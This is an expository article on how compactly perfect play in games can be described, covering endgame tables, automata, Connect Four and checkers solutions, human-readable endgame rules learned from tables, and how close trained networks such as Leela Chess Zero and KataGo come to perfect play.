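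Positions per byte can be misleading, though. An automaton that accepts every way of filling a 6×6 board with white pawns, black pawns and empty squares needs only 37 states for 1.5 × 10^17 boards. It would score far higher than any of Considine's sets but contain no information about who wins. The checkers databases also give one of three results for each position, while an automaton only records whether a position belongs to a set. Still, this seems unlikely to explain all of the 300-fold difference in the averages, and Considine did solve boards that other methods had not.

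An automaton with n^0.5 states still grows exponentially with the size of the board. The number of ways to fill half a board is roughly the square root of the number of ways to fill all of it, so the automaton has about as many states as there are possible half-boards. If chess positions compressed at the rates Considine found for Breakthrough, they would take somewhere between 10^20 and 10^31 states.

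Considine also tried the method on chess and on Amazons, in which queens move and then shoot arrows that permanently block squares. The gains were smaller in both games, although the automata still appeared to grow more slowly than the number of positions. The paper gives no exponents for either game. Considine suspects that each half-move multiplies the size of an automaton by some factor, and that the method gains little when this factor is close to the number of moves available.

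### Upper bounds and failed compressors

A compressed file and the program that reads it together describe the table, so their combined size is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. The values of all legal five-piece positions without castling rights can be described in about 3.2 billion bits, plus the reading program and the much smaller tables it uses for captures. Looking up a value takes about 17 microseconds on average. A better compression method might lower the bound.

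A compressor's failure to shrink a table doesn't put a lower bound on the length of the table's shortest description. A minimax program of a few thousand characters can compute the same values given enough time, so Syzygy's files are at least tens of thousands of times longer than the shortest description. Even if the description must produce each value within a strict time limit, the failure only shows that the table lacks the kinds of regularity the compressor can use.

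Parity shows how much smaller a decision diagram can be than the list of patterns produced by logic minimisation. In Nim, the player has to work out whether the number of 1s in a column is odd or even. A decision diagram can do this for 31 bits with 61 nodes, because after each bit it needs to distinguish only "odd so far" from "even so far". Logic minimisation can't replace any bit with a star, because changing any one bit changes the answer. It therefore needs a separate pattern for each of the 2^31 inputs, more than two billion. Someone who tried only logic minimisation might wrongly conclude that the table was incompressible.

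The four methods compress the five-piece chess tables to sizes on disk within a factor of four of one another. The three general methods start from the same raw bits, and Gomboc and Shelton deliberately left out even basic facts such as whether a king is in check. Syzygy uses captures and symmetry but not, say, whether a king can catch a pawn before it promotes. A description that used ideas like these could be much shorter, and none of the four programs was designed to look for one, so their similar results don't show that they are approaching the true information content of these endings.

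## Exchanging stored knowledge for search during play

Syzygy's files are small partly because the program that reads them tries captures before relying on a stored value. Most solvers similarly store less and compute more for each answer. Considine compares five methods for a game with n positions in which a forced win may take p half-moves.

| Method | Space | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | proportional to n | constant |
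| Compressed table | proportional to n, but several times smaller | constant |
| Finite automata | n^c, with c below 1 in experiments | constant |
| Quantified formulas | proportional to p | exponential in p |
| Minimax | proportional to log p | exponential in p |

The first three methods give an answer immediately because the computer did the computation when it built the table. An automaton reads each square of the board once, so its lookup time doesn't depend on how many positions it covers.

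A quantified formula states the question directly, in the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move …", with one layer of quantifiers for each half-move. The formula is easy to write, but a general-purpose solver then has to determine whether it is true. Considine notes that nobody has proved that this must take exponential time. Such a proof would show that P and PSPACE differ.

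None of the five methods gives a perfect player that is both small and fast. But a solver that stores part of the game and searches the rest can still do much better than one that only stores or only searches.

### Six ways to play Connect Four perfectly

Programmers have solved Connect Four with almost every mixture of storage and search.

| Method | Stored data | Time to choose a move | Solution |
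|---|---|---|---|
| Raw table | 14 TB | a few lookups | Strong |
| Compressed table | 350 GB | a few lookups | Strong |
| Decision diagrams | 89.6 GB | a few lookups | Strong |
| WeakC4 | about 150 KB | one pass over the board | Weak, first player only |
| Tromp's file with search | 12 KB | seconds | Strong |
| Search alone | none | 2 min 24 s from the empty board | Strong |

The sizes of the first two tables come from a Hacker News commenter quoting the WeakC4 project. Fourteen terabytes is about 25 bits for each of the 4.5 trillion positions. A table storing only the values, at two bits per position, would take 1.1 terabytes.

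*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) stores the values as decision diagrams, the structure that Gomboc and colleagues tried on chess endings. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. In 2014 another group estimated that a related method would take 93 days on a larger machine.

The computation succeeded with Böck's board encoding but ran out of memory with the usual one. The usual encoding uses 85 yes-or-no variables, two for each square and one for the side to move. Böck's uses 50, with one for each square, one for each square in an extra row, and one for the side to move. In each column, the highest 1 marks the first free square, and the digits below it give the colours of the discs.

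The diagrams use 0.16 bits per position, close to the 0.15 bits that Syzygy's value files use for six-piece chess endings. Nearly all of the diagrams' space stores results. A single diagram of about 60 million nodes can encode which positions are reachable, but recording who wins after 27 half-moves takes more than 1.1 billion nodes.

Tromp's file holds the results of the 67,557 positions that can arise after eight half-moves in which the game isn't over and the next move isn't forced. It stores five results in each byte, since they have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, and uses the 13 remaining byte values to shorten long runs of the same result. Before the eighth half-move, the program searches until it reaches positions in the file. After that, it searches to the end of the game, which takes only seconds because less of the game remains. Filling the file took about 40,000 hours of workstation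 time.

A program no longer needs the file. On Hacker News, Tromp showed a run that solved the game from the empty board on one core of a typical 2013 computer, after examining 1.48 billion positions. The program uses alpha-beta search, a version of minimax that skips moves that can no longer affect the result. If one reply refutes a move, the program needn't look at the other replies. It also keeps a temporary table of positions already examined, which takes about 66 megabytes of memory. The table saves a lot of work, because more than five million sequences of eight half-moves lead to only 184,275 different positions.

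Five of the six methods are comparable because they can handle any position. The sixth, WeakC4, covers only the games that its own moves allow. Even so, it is very compact. Takizawa's table for playing either colour from the start has 342 million entries, which would take about 85 megabytes at two bits each. Half of that would still be hundreds of times the size of WeakC4.

The WeakC4 project reserves the term "strong solution" for the huge table. Tromp objects that a 12-kilobyte file is enough if a few seconds of search are allowed. By that reasoning, a search program with no file is also a strong solution, so the size of a strong solution means little without a time limit. If a player may think for several minutes, a few kilobytes of search code are probably enough to describe perfect Connect Four. With a limit of a few seconds, the best known description grows by 12 kilobytes. If there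 is time only for lookups, the smallest description in the table is 89.6 gigabytes.

The first few kilobytes therefore save far more time per byte than the later gigabytes. Böck tested this on a harder question, how quickly the first player can force a win. The search found the answer, 41 half-moves, in 128 seconds without the 89.6-gigabyte table and in 9.2 seconds with it, about 14 times faster.

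### How the checkers proof combined the two

Neither storage nor search would have been enough to solve checkers alone. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, estimated that a table of all 5 × 10^20 positions would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. For search alone, they made deliberately optimistic assumptions. A game would last 70 half-moves, of which 23 would be captures with no choice, and the player would have eight options at each of the other 47. At its best, alpha-beta search examines only about the square root of the positions in the full tree, which leaves

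√(8^47) ≈ 10^21 positions.

Their proof worked forward from the start of the game and backward from its end. Retrograde analysis, the backward part, gave the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces. The team finished the eight-piece databases in 1996 after seven years, but repeated the computation in a month in 2001. They completed the ten-piece databases in 2005.

A program called the manager kept a tree of moves forward from the starting position and chose which positions to examine next. Chinook searched each one for about 15 seconds. If it found no definite result, a second program spent 100 seconds following the lines that seemed to need the least further work to prove. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so most lines soon reached a ten-piece position whose value was known.

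The manager used Chinook's estimates to choose which positions to examine, but the finished proof doesn't depend on them. At first the manager treated any estimate beyond a certain threshold as a win or a loss, and completed the proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold, resolved the positions whose estimates no longer passed, and repeated this until the proof contained only proven results.

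The stored tree contains about 10^7 positions, each backed by a search of about 10^7 more, so the forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions. Including the 3.9 × 10^13 positions in the databases, the proof used about one in every 3.6 million checkers positions, or fewer if the searches overlapped. Storing every line of play down to the databases would have taken many tens of terabytes. The finished player keeps only the top of the tree and repeats a search of about two minutes when a game leaves that stored part.

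The databases are about four million times smaller than the estimate for a full table, and the forward search was about ten million times smaller than the estimate for search alone. The first comparison overstates the gain from combining the methods, because a full table would be a strong solution and the proof is only a weak one, but the gain is real. The size of a search grows exponentially with its depth, so halving the depth reduces the size to its square root. The databases could therefore save a great deal of work even though they cover few positions.

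Playing perfectly may also take far less data than proving that the moves are right. Takizawa's semi-strong solution of Othello on a 6×6 board stores 97 million positions, from which a player of either colour can look up the best move and the exact winning margin. Verifying it takes another 42.9 billion positions, mostly to show that the rejected moves are no better. Neither count includes the searches that found the best moves. A strong solution would be much larger still. Takizawa tried to list all the reachable positions and ran out of storage after more than 4.4 trillion, all with at most 25 of the 36 squares filled.

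### Training against search in Hex

A neural player can also use search during play to make up for some of the knowledge that training did not store in its weights. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search it takes to make up for less training in Hex, using about 200 AlphaZero-style networks trained on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

Jones compared the players using Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at zero. Between the level of random play and zero, the best rating for a given amount of training was approximately

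Elo = 510 log₁₀ C − 430 b − 4400,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and b is the number of cells along one side of the board. Ten times as much training adds about 500 points. Making the board one cell wider and taller multiplies the training needed for perfect play by seven.

That sevenfold increase is small compared with the growth in the number of positions. A 9×9 board has about a hundred million times as many as an 8×8 board, so the networks can't be learning position by position. If the formula held on a 19×19 board, a rating of zero would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is within the reach of a large AI company. But this is a long extrapolation, from boards nine cells wide to one 19 cells wide, and nobody has a perfect player to test the result against.

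"Perfect" also has a limited meaning here. Jones's best networks, searching 64 positions per move, matched MoHex over 128 games. Each side moved first in half the games, and the first player wins Hex with perfect play. A network that always won when moving first would therefore score at least half the points, however it would have played in the many positions that never came up. The result is closer to a weak solution tested on a sample of games than to a strong solution.

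On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a player search about 15 times less at the same strength, until it was looking at only one position per move. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions a player might meet. Training also happens only once, whereas the player has to search at every move.

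As the search grew from one position to 512, each network's rating rose along an S-shaped curve that eventually flattened. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to one of these curves and accurately predicted the ratings for larger searches.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago, for both training and network size. When Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of training, the odds of winning follow a power law. At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training, the odds grow roughly as the amount of training to the power 1.25, so a player with twice its opponent's training wins about 70% of the games.

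### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to replace search in chess altogether. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They trained networks to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. During play, each network rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating.

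| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | none | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | none | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

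The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But it finished 412 points behind its teacher, Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach. They didn't know whether larger networks would close the gap. Stockfish doesn't play perfectly, so a network that matched it would not play perfectly either.

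Increasing the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added 40 rating points. If each further doubling added as much, the network would need about ten more doublings, to roughly 280 billion parameters, to match its teacher's rating. This estimate is rough because each rating has a margin of about 15 points and the training data stayed the same. By comparison, 400 simulations add 440 points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

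The network also had trouble finishing won games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however long it took, so the network could switch between plans without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by consulting Stockfish whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99%, so the player used some search in positions it was already winning. The network also couldn't anticipate repetitions, because its input didn't include earlier positions.

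Better network design can reduce the computation needed to play well without search. Ruoss and colleagues report that networks from the Leela Chess Zero team played better than their own, with about as many parameters and less computation, because the Leela networks' design was adapted to chess.

Language models have improved at chess too. AIcrowd's *Challenge Summary & Winner Announcement* measures entries by average centipawn loss, which is how far a player's moves fall short of an engine's choices, in hundredths of a pawn. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on a low setting, lost 68.6 centipawns per move, the organisers' own 4-billion-parameter model lost 71.9, and the best entry lost 19.4. A low average is weak evidence of perfect play, because a single move that throws away a win barely changes the average over a long game.

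### A contest for small engines

In November 2024 the international chess federation, FIDE, and Google launched a contest for chess programs that work well with little memory and computing power. The prize fund was $50,000, and entries closed on 11 February 2025. The forum thread *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (Pope, 2024) lists the limits as 64 kilobytes for the program, 5 megabytes of working memory and a single processor core. Each player had ten seconds to think, with a delay of a tenth of a second per move. These limits rule out large endgame tables and a network like the one Ruoss and colleagues trained.

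The organisers hoped to move the focus away from brute-force computation. H. G. Muller, who wrote Micro-Max, predicted in the thread that the limits would have the opposite effect and that only conventional alpha-beta programs with hand-written evaluations could win. Delorme thought that an older version of Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation would easily fit once its source code was compressed.

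CLIST's *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2025) lists at least 981 places in its standings from 6 March 2025. The entry in 77th place was rated 1,178, and the one in 981st was rated 330. These ratings compare the entries only with one another, so they don't measure how close any program came to perfect play or show whether Muller was right about the winning design.

### A steady price so far

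With the methods people have tried, strength rises fairly steadily with computing power. Jones looked for sudden jumps in the Hex results, which might have meant that a network had found a key insight, and saw none. Jones also noted that the results resemble a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning. If Hex worked like this, strength would come from sampling more strategies and not from discovering a rule, but Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

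The Hex curves reach the level of perfect play on small boards, and the compute required grows much more slowly than the number of positions. In chess, no measured curve comes near that level, and the results give no evidence of a small, fast perfect player just beyond the sizes researchers have tried.

These curves show what particular training methods achieve, so they can't rule out a much shorter description. Nothing in the struggles of AlphaZero-style networks with Nim would suggest that the nim-sum rule exists. In Finzi and colleagues' automaton experiment, the sudden drop came only after a long rise. In Connect Four, Böck's encoding and WeakC4's diagrams both saved space by describing positions in a better way, and no one could have predicted those savings from a curve measured with the older descriptions.

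## Attempts to turn perfect endgame tables into rules people can follow

Chess endgame tables are a good place to look for better ways to describe positions, because they give the correct result for every position they cover but don't explain it. When a person proposes a rule, a computer can test it on all of those positions. Since the 1970s, researchers have found complete, readable rules for some endings with three or four pieces, but have failed to find them for some with five.

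### King and pawn against king

When White has a king and a pawn against a lone king, the result usually depends on whether the pawn can promote. Chess books teach two main rules. One, the rule of the square, covers a pawn that runs without its king's help. Suppose White's pawn is on b5, White's king is far away, and Black's king is on f5. The pawn's square has corners at b5, b8, e8 and e5. If Black is to move, the king steps onto e6, inside the square, and catches the pawn. If White is to move, the pawn advances to b6, the square shrinks, and Black's king can't enter it in time.

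If the pawn can't promote alone, White's king has to reach one of the pawn's key squares. For a pawn on e4, these are d6, e6 and f6, and White wins with the king on any of them, no matter whose move it is. The key squares explain the zugzwang described earlier, with White's king on e5 and Black's on e7. If Black has to move, Black's king must step aside and let White's king reach a key square, but if White has to move, Black can guard all three.

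*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) describes a textbook that teaches the ending with principles like these and about a dozen examples. This is enough for a human player, but a programmer would find that the text doesn't specify correct play. The reader fills the gaps with a little search, as with the eight rules for tic-tac-toe.

Programs need explicit rules. A program from 1975 judged about 98% of positions correctly. In 1977 Don Beal wrote a table of 48 rules that was fast and always right, but Shapiro calls the rules completely opaque to human inspection, and people couldn't learn the ending from them.

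Shapiro wanted rules that were correct and readable. He used ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that learns decision trees, which are trees of tests on a position, from examples. Before Shapiro ran ID3, the chess expert Tim Niblett split the ending into smaller problems, such as whether the pawn can promote without help from its king, and helped choose the features the trees could test.

The result was six small trees, with about 80 nodes in total, that correctly classify all 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. The top tree is a chain of six tests. If the pawn can run, White wins. If it can't, White still wins if White can force a certain favourable arrangement of king and pawn. The other four tests are applied in the same way. Shapiro's team had to add the last one for positions where White has two plans and Black can stop either one but not both.

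ID3 also produced 128 perfect trees from the same features without Niblett's division of the problem. They were harder to understand, and most were slower to run. Even the structured trees look simpler than they are, because most of their questions are answered by small programs. Shapiro admits that some of these programs became cumbersome and opaque as the team fixed individual errors.

### A pawn on a7 against a rook

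Shapiro's harder test gave Black a rook and put White's pawn on a7, one square from promotion, with White to move. White wins unless Black can delay the promotion and profit from the delay. For example, if White's king stands on the a-file when the pawn promotes, Black's rook may be able to give check along the file. The king has to step aside, and the rook takes the new queen behind it.

None of the chess books Shapiro consulted covered this ending, and the masters he spoke to thought nobody could write complete rules for it by hand. Shapiro and two students, none of them strong players, wrote the first trees without a table to check them against. The American master Danny Kopec then supplied batches of examples meant to break the rules. When a table became available, Shapiro tested each version on all 209,718 positions.

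| Version | Examples so far | Positions judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 1,918 |
| Second | 181 | 227 |
| Third | 261 | 69 |
| Fourth | 364 | 15 |

The first version took four weeks and was right 99.1% of the time. Removing nearly all the remaining errors took another six weeks. Using the table, Shapiro fixed the last 15 errors in under two hours.

The finished rules consist of nine trees with 108 nodes, and no tree uses more than seven features. A player can use them to work out whether White can win, but they don't give the winning moves. A program can turn the trees into English explanations. Shapiro thought this text could serve as a training manual, but the thesis doesn't report a test with learners.

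Much of the knowledge is in how the experts divided the problem. Sixty-one examples were enough to build the nine trees within that division. Without the division, trees built from the same examples were right only 72% of the time on average, while always guessing "White wins" would be right 62% of the time.

The rules are readable, but they may not be much shorter than the table. The 36 basic features take about fifteen statements of code each, or some 540 in all. At 30 characters a statement, that makes about 16 kilobytes. A table with one bit per position takes 26 kilobytes, and compression would shrink it further. So a readable description need not be the shortest one, and we can't judge from the size of a compressed file whether people could understand an ending.

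A rule can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In two positions where White was already checkmated, Shapiro's trees correctly classified the position as one White couldn't win, but only because unrelated tests happened to give that answer. This would not matter in a program used only for its results, but it would mislead a student who read the explanation.

### Other learned rules

Quinlan had earlier used ID3 to build decision trees for rook against knight, which determined only whether the knight's side would lose within two or three half-moves. The trees were accurate and fast but hard to read, and finding suitable features for the three-half-move version took about two months. Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, wanted programs to produce rules that people could use. His 1982 paper, *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, compares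 Quinlan's trees with a table of 428 combinations of features.

Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton tried logic programs, which can express relations such as "the two kings face each other with one square between them". For the endgame of king and rook against king, they looked for rules that gave the exact number of moves to mate. White needs at most 16 moves, but their exact rules covered only positions fairly close to mate.

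The pattern is similar outside chess. In *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi*, van Rijn and Vis (2016) studied a Chinese game in which animals of different strengths race to reach the opponent's den. They built perfect decision trees for every ending with two pieces, using a few features such as which piece is closer to the den and whether the distance between the pieces is odd or even. They also found a rule players can use, which is that these endings are never draws when the two pieces have equal strength. They preferred one simpler tree, though it misjudges 16 positions.

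The two-piece tables contain 160,068 positions, while the four-piece tables contain 9.7 billion. Van Rijn and Vis left trees for the larger tables to future work.

Without game-specific features, the rules are far longer. Gomboc and Shelton started from the raw squares, and after the first round of merging they still had 29,920 patterns for the six chess endings with two or three pieces. Later rounds removed more, but Niblett's concepts had shortened his rules a great deal, and a general compressor would not have them.

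### The human window

At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs presented a table for queen against rook. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) says that Thompson computed all four million positions because nobody had a complete set of rules for the ending. The side with the queen can nearly always win, and chess masters believed they knew how. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, repeatedly failed to beat the table's perfect defence.

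They wanted to know the ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not explain them. The table contained only the right move for each position, with no information about goals or plans.

Practice helped at least one player. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet Thompson that he could win the ending within the 50 moves that the rules allow. He failed at first, then studied the ending, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. Perfect play would have won that position in 31 moves, so Browne had learned to win the ending, but not as quickly as the table.

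Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, explain it with two extremes, search and storage. Minimax search falls outside the window because nobody can carry it out in their head. A printed table of stored moves is also outside it, because the entries don't include reasons for the moves. Thompson's table would fill 10,000 pages at 400 entries a page.

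Between these extremes, a program can store some knowledge and do a little search. Some programs use rules that match types of position with moves. Others split the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and search only far enough to reach the next goal. With a goal such as "drive the king to the edge", the search is shallow enough for a person to do, and the player can see what the moves are for. But if there are too many stages, the player can't remember them.

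The window limits how much memory and calculation the rules can require, and what form they can take. Shapiro concluded from his experiments that people can work with a decision tree if it is a simple chain of no more than about seven tests. A large tree may therefore have to be split into several small ones, each representing a concept the player recognises. For each task, Michie treated it as an open question whether any program fits inside the window.

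Michie's interest was practical. Shapiro describes a case at the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands, as do van Emden and Vellino. Operators there supervised a computer that controlled a rolling mill. They couldn't follow its decisions, so they tended to stand back and then intervened too late. According to Shapiro, productivity fell below that of plants using traditional methods.

### Two bishops against a knight

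The best-known attempt to learn from a table concerns a five-piece ending, king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a defensive formation near a corner, with the knight next to its king, and chess players long believed that it secured a draw. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, although capturing the knight or giving mate can take up to 66 moves. The fifty-move rule would turn many of these wins into draws.

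White can drive the defenders out of their corner, but Black then tries to set up the same formation in another. During this long middle phase, many of White's best moves seem to have no purpose. Knowing that the position is won doesn't help a player see which move brings the win closer.

John Roycroft, an expert on endgame studies, tried to master the ending by studying the table. He worked with Michie and the computer scientist Ivan Bratko, who hoped to turn what he learned into a compact body of knowledge. Roycroft had a better chance than almost any other player, since he had time to study and could look up any position in the table. He learned a good deal about the stages of the win, but neither he nor his colleagues found a complete set of rules that would let a person win reliably.

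Larger tables contain much longer wins. In the early 1990s Lewis Stiller found a win with rook and knight against two knights that takes 243 moves to reach a decisive capture, and the seven-piece win mentioned earlier takes 517. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster would handle Stiller's endings no better than a beginner. Most of such a game shows no familiar sign of progress, such as a king getting closer to the edge.

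A long win can be easy to explain. A player could win a game of Nim that lasted thousands of moves by making the nim-sum zero on every turn. The long chess endings seem to lack a quantity that people can compute to see whether the attacker is getting closer to a win.

Tables have still taught players a lot about individual endings. Between 1992 and 1995, the grandmaster John Nunn published three books based on Thompson's tables, covering more than twenty combinations of pieces. Nunn explained typical positions, mistakes and winning methods, and expected such explanations to become easier to use. His books improve a reader's chances but don't give a rule for every position.

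### Rules that win slowly

Much of a table's complexity comes from its insistence on the fastest win. King and rook against king shows how much simpler the task becomes if any win will do. Bratko's textbook on the programming language Prolog gives White five pieces of advice, in order of priority:

1. Mate in two moves if possible.
2. Otherwise, use the rook to shrink the area open to Black's king.
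3. Otherwise, bring White's king closer.
4. Otherwise, make a waiting move that keeps the gains so far.
5. If none of this works, put the rook between the two kings.

A short search finds a move that follows the first applicable piece of advice without losing the rook. The area open to Black's king is a rough measure of progress, so the player doesn't need to know the exact distance to mate. Bain and Muggleton were looking for that exact distance, which was a much harder problem even with the same pieces.

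In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) tried to find long-term plans automatically. Their method uses a table's distances to mate to divide an ending into stages with different objectives. For each stage, it learns a separate way of evaluating positions, which a minimax search then uses to choose moves. They applied it to endings including queen against rook, and aimed to reach goals reliably even if that took more moves than necessary.

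Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Sadikov and Bratko later worked on bishop and knight against king, which many strong players find difficult. White can force mate in at most 33 moves, but has to drive Black's king to a corner of the bishop's colour. A chess teacher described useful goals, and a learning program turned the descriptions into rules. When the rules failed on a position, the program showed it to the teacher, who explained what was different about it. With this method, called argument-based machine learning, experts only have to explain particular cases, which they usually find easier than stating a complete theory.

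The result was an ordered list of goals, with example games and diagrams. Three chess teachers judged the material suitable for lessons. Their approval is encouraging, but weaker evidence than a test of whether students could force checkmate after reading it.

A written strategy may also depend on judgements that it doesn't explain. Wästlund, who studied the bishop and knight mate on larger boards, found an earlier general method hard to verify. One of its instructions, for instance, is that the knight "approaches", without making clear exactly where it should go. A student can often work that out, but then the strategy looks short partly because it leaves some of the search to the student. Strategies that let a computer choose each move are easier to test, because a program can play them against the table's best defence from every starting position.

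### Do people play better with the rules?

In 1988 Michie proposed a strict standard he called ultra-strong machine learning. A program meets it if people who study its rules perform better than people who study only the examples, so it isn't enough for the rules to look simple.

Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues reported such a test in 2021, using a disguised version of tic-tac-toe so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. A program learned winning strategies as logical rules, and some participants received explanations based on those rules while others learned by themselves. The researchers required in advance that a rule be simple enough to learn and that following it take less mental work than finding the answer without it. These requirements are close to the limits on memory and calculation in Michie's human window.

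Participants did significantly better with rules that met both limits, but with rules that broke them, they did significantly worse than people who had received no help. A correct explanation can therefore make a learner do worse, perhaps because trying to follow it takes attention away from simpler methods.

The game was tiny, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether a master could learn to play two bishops against a knight from a good set of rules. It does suggest that endgame rules should be tested on players. A set of trees like Shapiro's might help a student, or it might take more effort to use than working out each position.

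### No short rules, or no good concepts?

The failures could mean that these endings have no rules short enough for people, or that nobody has found the right concepts. Roycroft's experience somewhat supports the first explanation, since a dedicated expert with perfect information found no complete rules for five pieces. Shapiro's exceptions also support it, since three weak players reached 99.1% accuracy in four weeks, but each later batch of corrections removed fewer errors. If larger endings have many more exceptions, nobody will be able to memorize them all.

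People have searched very few of the possible concepts, and they have sometimes been wrongly pessimistic about what rules could be found. The masters Shapiro consulted were confident that nobody could write complete rules for the pawn on a7 by hand, and within months a small team had produced them with a learning program. Shapiro's trees also showed that a perfect account of king and pawn against king could be readable, though Beal's 48 opaque rules might have suggested otherwise.

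Muggleton's program Duce went further by proposing new concepts itself. It searched for combinations of features that would shorten a set of examples, then prompted an expert to say whether each combination made sense. On Shapiro's rook ending, it found a new way to divide the problem, and Bratko judged its concepts meaningful. Shapiro's team had still supplied the basic features, which made Duce's task considerably easier.

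For endings with three pieces and a few with four, the successes support the more hopeful explanation. The evidence on two bishops against a knight is inconclusive. Rook and pawn against rook, also a five-piece ending, is far more common in practice. Roycroft told Shapiro that the greatest experts could neither play it reliably nor explain it fully.

Accepting a few exceptions makes rules much shorter, but the share of wins they throw away may be higher than their error rate per move. If a rule gives a move that keeps the win 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of making no error over a win that takes 50 moves. A mistake that only delays the win does no harm unless the game becomes a draw under the fifty-move rule, so for a short rule, avoiding moves that throw away the win is far more important than finding the fastest one.

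Language models could greatly reduce the work of searching for concepts. A model can write a candidate feature as a short program, and a computer can then use the table to find positions where the feature fails. Garrido Merchán's language model did something similar for tic-tac-toe. If a search through many thousands of concepts found no short rules for two bishops against a knight, that would be stronger evidence than Roycroft's failure that no such rules exist, though not proof.

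## How close trained networks come to perfect play, and what they can store

Training a network is another way to compress good play. Leela Chess Zero's network is far smaller than the seven-piece tables, yet it suggests a sensible move in almost any chess position. Nobody can check those suggestions for a full board, but endgame tables and exact solvers give the right answers for some positions. Researchers can therefore count the mistakes strong players make there.

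### Leela Chess Zero with three and four pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela on chess endings with three and four pieces, using the strongest network in its series up to May 2021. They left out positions where every legal move gives the same result, and counted any move that made the result worse as a mistake. They first tested the network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, and then added a search of 400 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play and evaluates the position it reaches.

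| Ending (plus kings) | Positions tested | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

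Across the four-piece endings, the network alone made mistakes in 0.23% of positions, and search reduced this to about one in 29,000. Training made a similar difference. Without search, an early version of the network made mistakes in 10% of the same positions.

The mistakes were more common in unusual positions. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions are draws. The network alone threw away 2% of these draws but only 0.15% of the wins. When Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by distance to checkmate, the groups with the fewest positions tended to have the highest error rates. We would expect this if the network learns common positions best, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind of position came up in training.

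A small search can also pick the wrong move. In one position, with fewer than about 12,000 simulations, Leela chose a king move that only draws.

A player could pass the test without ever giving checkmate, as long as its moves kept every won position won. Garrido Merchán also required players to finish the game. The language model's hand-written networks rarely did, succeeding 0.57% of the time with king and rook against king and 9.13% of the time with king and queen against king. The only exact version stored a separate entry for every position.

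Later work looked at harder endings. In the talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues describe a test on king, queen and rook against king and queen, where draws were much harder for Leela to hold than wins. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, report that some difficult five-piece endings are far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search. They also recall that when John Romein and Henri Bal solved the board game awari, two programs that people had thought almost perfect turned out to choose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

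### KataGo in solved Go endings

A Go board fills up as play goes on, so the game has no endings with only a few stones to tabulate. Husna and Müller instead tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 endgame problems from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. In each problem, White is to move and can win by half a point. They also used modified versions, in which an exact solver can split the board into independent regions. They had the solver play nine of these to the end, which gave another 126 positions.

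On the original problems, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with a search of 100 positions. On the 126 positions from the solver's games, the figures were 94% and 98%. Those positions are easier because they often have several winning moves and less of the board is undecided.

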